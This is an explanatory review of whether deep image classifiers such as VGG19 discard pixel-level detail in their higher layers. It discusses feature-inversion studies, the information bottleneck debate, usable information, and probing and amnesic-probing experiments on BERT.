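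Comparisons between networks support this view. Other classifiers generally failed to recognise the images that Feather and colleagues had matched to late layers of ResNet-50, although those classifiers agree much better on photographs. The false matches therefore seem to depend largely on one network's particular weights. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) matches images to several networks at once, switching between networks every few steps. Images matched to late layers of a single network were still unrecognisable, but those matched to several networks were easier to recognise. Part of the improvement may come from having more activations to match.

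Feather and colleagues left out image priors because they wanted to know whether a network ignores the same differences between images as human vision does. An unnatural image that produces the same activations as a photograph is evidence that the network differs from human vision, whether or not a prior would exclude that image. It interferes with recovering the photograph only if the method's prior fails to exclude it. Total variation excludes static but allows many smooth images that look nothing like photographs, so a search that uses it can still end at a false match.

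Restricting the search to natural images helps much less with fine detail. If one tuft of a dog's fur moves by a pixel, the new picture is as natural as the original. Even a perfect model of natural images couldn't identify the original, so that information has to come from the activations. Inversions that start from noise and still look like noise provide almost no evidence about whether conv4 or conv5 activations can distinguish two such pictures.

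Counting bits gives a partial answer for the fully connected layers. Camera noise makes the last bit of many colour values hard to predict. If each of the 150,528 values in a photograph contained just one unpredictable bit, telling the possible photographs apart would take 150,528 bits. Fc6 can hold only 131,072, so most photographs could not be recovered exactly from it, even with a perfect prior. Shrinking and compressing a photograph removes some of this noise, so the number of bits needed may be lower. Conv5_1 can hold 3.2 million bits and conv4_3 can hold 12.8 million, so this count doesn't rule out exact recovery from either layer.

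## Do the recovered images refute the claim that high layers discard pixel-level detail?

The answer depends on what "discard" means, and the claim has at least three versions. The first is that high layers hold no pixel-level detail at all, the second is that deeper layers hold less of it, and the third is that the detail is still there but the network doesn't use it, so the category scores would be the same without it.

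One clear recovery from a high layer is enough to refute the claim that such layers hold no detail. The claim that detail declines with depth rests partly on logic, since detail lost at one layer can't reappear at a later one. Recovered images could show that the decline is small, but not that it reverses. They don't directly show whether the network uses the detail, because inversion doesn't involve the layers above the chosen one.

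People often conflate these versions of the claim. Dosovitskiy and Brox write that researchers expect classifiers to "discard information irrelevant for the task", which assumes that if a classifier doesn't use information, it probably doesn't keep it. The invertible classifier i-RevNet shows that this inference can fail, since it keeps the whole image until its final stage and classifies about as well as an ordinary network.

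### The argument from recovery

The case against the claim has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If a layer has discarded a detail, no method can return that detail from the activations alone.
2. Feature inversion returns pixel-level detail from the activations of layer L alone.
3. Therefore, layer L has not discarded that detail.

The first premise is almost true by definition, but it holds only if "return" means that the detail in the recovered image changes when the detail in the original changes. If two photographs have the same activations, any method that uses only those activations treats them alike and can be right about at most one of them. It can still be right about that one by luck. If a layer has lost whether a dog's fur is parted on the left or the right, a generator that always draws the parting on the left will be right about many dogs. The test with red, green and blue apples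 showed that, in AlexNet, the recovered colour changes with the original colour. The published recoveries from VGG19 include no matched pairs that would test this for fine texture.

The second premise depends on the meaning of "alone". Every search also uses the network's weights, which can themselves affect how the picture looks. Mahendran and Vedaldi found large green regions in some reconstructions, including those from AlexNet's fully connected layers. They think the network caused these, because their smoothness penalty treats all three colour channels equally. Most searches also use an image prior. When Mahendran and Vedaldi gradually removed theirs, fine-grained random noise came to dominate the pictures and made them harder to interpret.

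It seems reasonable to allow a prior that is unlikely to supply the detail in question. Total variation with squared differences meets this condition fairly well because it tends to blur fine edges, so a fine edge that appears in the right place probably came from the activations. A pretrained generator is much less suitable, and the deep image prior is somewhere in between.

The answer also depends on what "detail" means. Onoo and colleagues use a threshold, and Shirakawa and colleagues judge by eye. Neither method requires exact pixel values, so neither set of results contradicts the narrower claim that conv4_3 loses them.

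Finally, the argument counts against the claim only if L is a high layer. Conv4_3 is the 11th of 19 layers, just past the middle. But people usually expect high layers to lose detail because their receptive fields are large, and at conv4_3 the fields are already 100 pixels wide. Conv4_3 is therefore a fair test of that reasoning, though it can't show how much detail the layers above it keep.

With these readings, the first two versions of the claim fare as follows in VGG19:

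| Layers | "They hold no pixel-level detail" | "They hold less than the layers below" |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 to conv3 | False | Any loss is small for photographs |
| conv4 | Probably false, at least for many photographs | Supported by the drop in noise tolerance and the greater variation between photographs |
| conv5 | Unsettled, because the good recoveries rely on generators | Supported by all three of the searches that Shirakawa and colleagues ran |
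| fc6 to fc8 | Not refuted, since AlexNet's equivalents gave back colour and layout but little fine detail | True, because these layers are too small to keep everything |

### Does "almost the entire level" go too far?

Shirakawa and colleagues word their conclusion more strongly in some places than in others. They first call the common view "not entirely accurate", then say that earlier studies challenge the idea that higher layers discard "all pixel-level information". From their own test, they conclude that "much of the input information is preserved across almost the entire level".

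The paper's good recovery from conv4_3 is enough to support the first two statements, but the last goes further than the evidence. The highest layer with a reasonable recovery was the 15th of 19, and that recovery required a generator trained on photographs. With total variation, the limit was about 58 percent of the way up the network. There was no successful recovery from conv5_4 or the fully connected layers. "Much of the input information" is also a claim about quantity, but the paper doesn't measure how much information the recovered pictures contain.

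The paper also cites autoencoders, which show that a small layer can preserve an image. But autoencoders are trained to do this, as Shirakawa and colleagues acknowledge, and VGG19 is not.

Onoo and colleagues word their claim more cautiously in their discussion, where they challenge the assumption that abstraction "necessarily discards input details". Good recoveries from the middle layers of a classifier are enough to support this challenge, even if most of the detail is lost a few layers later.

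### Does training compress the input?

A separate line of research seemed to give the claim theoretical support. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, reported that networks spend most of their training reducing the information that their layers carry about the input. They measured this as mutual information, the number of bits that a layer's activations T reveal about the input X:

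I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T)

H(X) is the uncertainty about the input before seeing the activations, and H(X|T) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. With eight equally likely images, the initial uncertainty is 3 bits. If a layer gives one output for four of them and another for the remaining four, seeing the output narrows the choice to four images. That leaves 2 bits, so the mutual information is 1 bit.

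The study is based on information bottleneck theory, in which a good layer keeps the information needed to predict the label Y and discards as much of the rest as possible. Such a layer minimises I(X;T) − β I(T;Y), where X is the input, T is the layer's representation, and β sets the weight of information about the label relative to information about the input.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tested the idea on very small networks, with layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units. The input was a string of 12 binary values, which gives 4,096 possible patterns and 12 bits of uncertainty. The units used tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. To estimate mutual information, they divided each unit's output range into 30 equal bins and treated all values in a bin as the same. They repeated this for 50 random initialisations.

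The layers gained information about the label in a short first phase, then lost information about the input in a much longer second phase. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby believed that this compression was largely what prevented overfitting, which is when a network does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. They expected the same phases in large networks but did not test any.

This result is about how a network changes during training, whereas the claim about high layers is about how the layers of a trained network differ. Still, if training removed most of the information that a classifier doesn't need, it would be surprising to recover images well from the upper layers of VGG19.

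#### The choice of activation function

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues reproduced the result with the original code. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, the activation function VGG19 uses, the compression phase disappeared. Information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. They found the same difference between tanh and ReLU in larger networks trained on handwritten digits.

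They trace the compression to how tanh outputs fall into bins. If a unit multiplies its input by a weight of 1 and applies tanh, inputs of 0.5 and 1.5 give 0.46 and 0.91, which fall into different bins. If training raises the weight to 10, the outputs become 0.9999092 and 0.9999999999998. Both fall into the top bin, so the estimate counts them as identical, although they still differ. ReLU has no upper limit, so large values continue to spread out as the weights grow.

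Saxe and colleagues argue that the measured loss reflects an assumption the researchers made, because the network itself does no binning. They also found networks that performed well on new examples without compressing, and others that compressed but performed poorly.

*Information Bottleneck* (2021) recounts that a response during the public review of their paper accused Saxe and colleagues of not knowing how to estimate mutual information correctly. But Saxe and colleagues had obtained similar results with two other estimators, so the binning method alone can't explain the difference between tanh and ReLU.

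One of their experiments supports a narrower version of the compression idea. When only part of the input was relevant to the task, the layers' information about the irrelevant part fell during training, even though their total information about the input rose. The fall happened while the network was learning the task, not in a separate compression phase. A classifier might therefore lose some kinds of visual detail even if its total information about images grows.

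#### Why mutual information is the wrong measure here

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that the true mutual information between the input and each layer's activations in the original tanh networks could not have changed during training. These networks are deterministic, so the same input always gives the same activations. Because tanh always rises when its input rises, different inputs also give different activations for almost every set of weights. The activations therefore identify the input exactly, and the mutual information stays at 12 bits in every layer. If the inputs were continuous, it would be infinite.

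The result depends on the bin size. As Goldfeld and colleagues made the bins smaller, the estimates approached the full 12 bits and the compression disappeared. They conclude that the earlier studies had measured clustering, the tendency of inputs from the same category to produce similar activations. Training does cause clustering, but two activations can be very close together and still differ.

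This proof doesn't cover VGG19, because a ReLU can map different inputs to the same output. But a similar problem arises in practice. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 photographs, and picking out one of them takes about 15.6 bits. If no two of these photographs produce the same category scores, fc8 has about 15.6 bits of mutual information with the input, and so does every earlier layer. Mutual information would then be the same for conv1_1 and fc8, although a picture recovered from conv1_1 is far better than one recovered from fc8.

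Goldfeld and colleagues saw something similar in a small convolutional network for handwritten digits. They recorded only whether each hidden unit's output was positive, and this was enough to distinguish nearly all of the 10,000 test images, despite two max-pooling steps.

Later studies have not settled whether convolutional networks compress. *What Information Does a ResNet Compress?* (2020) used decoders instead of bins and reported compression in networks with ReLU-type functions. According to Spiridonov and colleagues, another study found both training phases in VGG-16 on small images, but its estimates of mutual information increased with depth at one layer. Mutual information can't increase with depth, so at least some of those estimates must have been wrong. A 2023 review, *To Compress or Not to Compress*, calls the findings on compression in supervised networks inconsistent.

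### Information that a limited decoder can use

Mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted encrypted messages. In principle the messages contain the enemy's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are useless to anyone who can't.

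Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a set V of permitted decoders. For a layer's activations T and the input image X, their definition becomes

I_V(T → X) = H_V(X) − H_V(X|T)

Each decoder assigns probabilities to the possible images, and its error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one. H_V(X|T) is the lowest average error that any decoder in V can achieve with the activations, and H_V(X) is the lowest without them. If V contains every possible decoder, the difference H_V(X) − H_V(X|T) is ordinary mutual information.

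Suppose two units with outputs a and b encode one pixel. When the pixel is black, (a, b) is either (0, 0) or (1, 1), and when it is white, (a, b) is either (0, 1) or (1, 0), with all four equally likely. The two outputs determine the pixel, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But a linear decoder, which can only add up weighted outputs, can do no better than guess. If the next layer computes ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a), the sum of its units is 0 for black and 1 for white, so a linear decoder can now recover the pixel perfectly.

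Usable information can therefore increase with depth, although mutual information cannot. Usable information can also fall while mutual information stays the same. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that this gap between the two can arise when an encoding is highly nonlinear. If images recovered from deeper layers of VGG19 are worse, the detail has either disappeared or become harder to decode.

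#### What inversion measures

Inversion is closer to a test of usable information than of mutual information, because its result depends on the prior, the starting point and the number of steps. The decoder also matters. At AlexNet's fc6, the image errors imply that Dosovitskiy and Brox's 2015 network recovered roughly 48 percent of the image variance and their 2016 network, trained on image error alone, roughly 58 percent. Mahendran and Vedaldi's search had a larger image error at that layer than always returning the average photograph.

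A successful recovery sets a minimum for how much of the image a layer holds, and a better decoder may raise that minimum. Spiridonov and colleagues likewise describe their layer-by-layer scores as relative to the decoder, and wider decoders continued to recover more wherever a layer was a real bottleneck.

The definition also suggests accounting for the image prior by subtracting what the decoder could predict without the activations. This removes the part of a generator's performance that comes from having learned what photographs generally look like. Inversion studies usually report only how well the search performs with the activations.

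This subtraction doesn't remove everything that a generator infers. If the activations indicate grass and the generator colours it green, the correct colour still counts as usable information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* describes a conditional version that measures what a decoder gains beyond the information another variable provides. If that variable were a half-resolution copy of the photograph, the result would show how much the activations add about fine detail. If the decoder were also given the category, textures typical of that category would no longer count.

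### Is whatever can be recovered also represented?

Onoo and colleagues define representation as recoverability. They contrast this with what they call the causal view, in which activations represent the input that produced them. The causal view has trouble explaining mistakes and experiences that have no outside source. For example, a person may see a rope and report a snake, and two lines of equal length look unequal in the Müller-Lyer illusion. A sleeping person may also dream of a dog when there is nothing to see.

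In their definition, activations h represent a signal s if

s = π(h)

where π is a readout, any procedure that turns activations into a signal. If the readout gives something other than the truth, the activations misrepresent the input. In the rope example, the readout is the person's report, so the brain activity represents a snake, although a rope caused it. Dreams fit the definition as well, because it doesn't require an input. Researchers have trained decoders on brain activity from people who were awake and then used them to read out what people saw in dreams.

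For VGG19, the readout is feature inversion. Suppose a patch of static produces exactly the same activations as a photograph, and inversion returns the photograph. If activations represent whatever the readout recovers from them, these represent the photograph even when the static produced them. On the causal view, they would represent the static in that case.

The main objection is that VGG19 never reconstructs the photograph from its activations. It only passes the activations at conv4_3 to the next layer. Researchers run the inversion from outside the network, as a search of up to 10,000 steps. By contrast, when a person mistakes a rope for a snake and says "snake", that readout is part of the person's behaviour.

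This objection has support in a theory that Onoo and colleagues cite. The philosopher Ruth Millikan ties what a state represents to its function for the part of the system that uses it. By that standard, what the activations represent depends on what later layers do with them, and a detail that only an outside search can extract might not be represented at all.

The choice of readout also matters more than Onoo and colleagues suggest. They chose inversion because "if input-level information is present anywhere in the feature, inversion will retrieve it". But the early searches on AlexNet's fc8 missed colour and position that a trained decoder later recovered. As they point out, the definition of "represents" works with any readout, so the same activations can represent different things under different readouts. This is acceptable if "represents" only means "allows this method to recover",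 but misleading if readers take it to mean that the network uses the detail.

### Detail that is present but unused

Research on language models shows that a network can contain information that isn't useful to it. Researchers usually test for such information by probing, which means training a small classifier to predict some property from the network's activations. Like inversion, probing shows that an outside decoder can extract the information.

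Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version, the main verb of every training sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes could still identify the tense of new sentences from the networks' activations. In one type of network, their accuracy was 82.8 percent, compared with 82.9 percent when the training sentences had mixed tenses and 50 percent for guessing. Much of this information came from the networks' pretrained word vectors. In a similar comparison, accuracy fell from 82.5 to 61.4 percent when the networks started with random word vectors instead.

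Pixel detail in VGG19 could be left over in the same way. Some detail from the photograph may reach conv4_3 simply because no earlier layer removed it.

#### Removing information and watching the output

Finding out whether a network uses some information requires an intervention, which means changing the activations and seeing what happens later in the network. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe to find a property, removed the directions in the activations that the probe relied on, and repeated this until no new linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common answer. They then ran the rest of the model on the altered activations. For a single direction w of length 1, the removal step is

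h̃ = h − (h · w) w

which sets the activations' component along w to zero and leaves the others unchanged. As a control, Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions, since any large change can harm a model. These are three of their results, in percent:

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
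|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85 | 36 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Broad part of speech | 92 | 264 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Grammatical role | 76 | 738 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

A probe could easily detect where phrases began, but removing that information did not harm word prediction. Removing part-of-speech information harmed it a lot, far more than removing random directions did. Across all the properties tested, probe accuracy was not significantly related to a property's importance for the task.

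These tests used ordinary text in which BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7 to 56.9 percent, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5 percent. Whether a network uses some information can therefore depend on the task.

#### What this would involve in VGG19

If a search uses a layer's values from before the ReLU, as Shirakawa and colleagues appear to have done with VGG19, some of the detail it recovers may come only from the sizes of negative values. No experiment is needed to show that the network doesn't use this detail. ReLU sets every negative value to zero, so replacing those values with different negative numbers would leave every later layer and every category score unchanged.

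The positive activations are harder to test. Replacing a photograph's conv4_3 activations with those of a blurred copy would have the same effect as giving VGG19 the blurred copy. A change in the scores would show only that the network needs fine detail somewhere. Early layers might use individual hairs to detect fur, after which the hairs' exact positions no longer matter. The blurred copy would lack both the hairs and the signal for fur.

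A better test would remove the exact positions at conv4_3 but keep the signal for fur. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) sets out four checks that could guide it:

1. Show that a decoder can recover the fine detail from the layer.
2. Remove that detail from the activations and see whether classification gets worse.
3. Compare the damage with the effect of removing the same amount of random information.
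4. Put the detail back and see whether classification recovers.

In BERT, removing 738 random directions cut word prediction from 94.1 to 12.3 percent, so the further drop from removing grammatical role is hard to interpret. Fine detail in a photograph varies in tens of thousands of independent ways, so removing all of it could likewise destroy most of the layer. A linear method might also leave detail that a more powerful decoder could recover. Starting with one narrow kind of detail, such as the direction of the hairs in a patch of fur, would be more practical.

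Activation patching copies activations from one input into the network's run on another, so researchers don't have to remove every trace of a property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, explains that removal tests whether information matters to a model's behaviour, while patching tests whether it is enough to produce that behaviour. In VGG19, researchers could take two photographs that differ only in how the hairs lie and swap just the activations that encode the difference. If the category scores stayed the same over many such pairs, VGG19 probably does not use that detail to classify, however well a search could recover it.

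Some fine detail affects the scores of standard classifiers, since changes too faint for people to notice can make a classifier give the wrong label. But the detail that affects the scores may not be the hairs and leaves that people look for in a recovered photograph.
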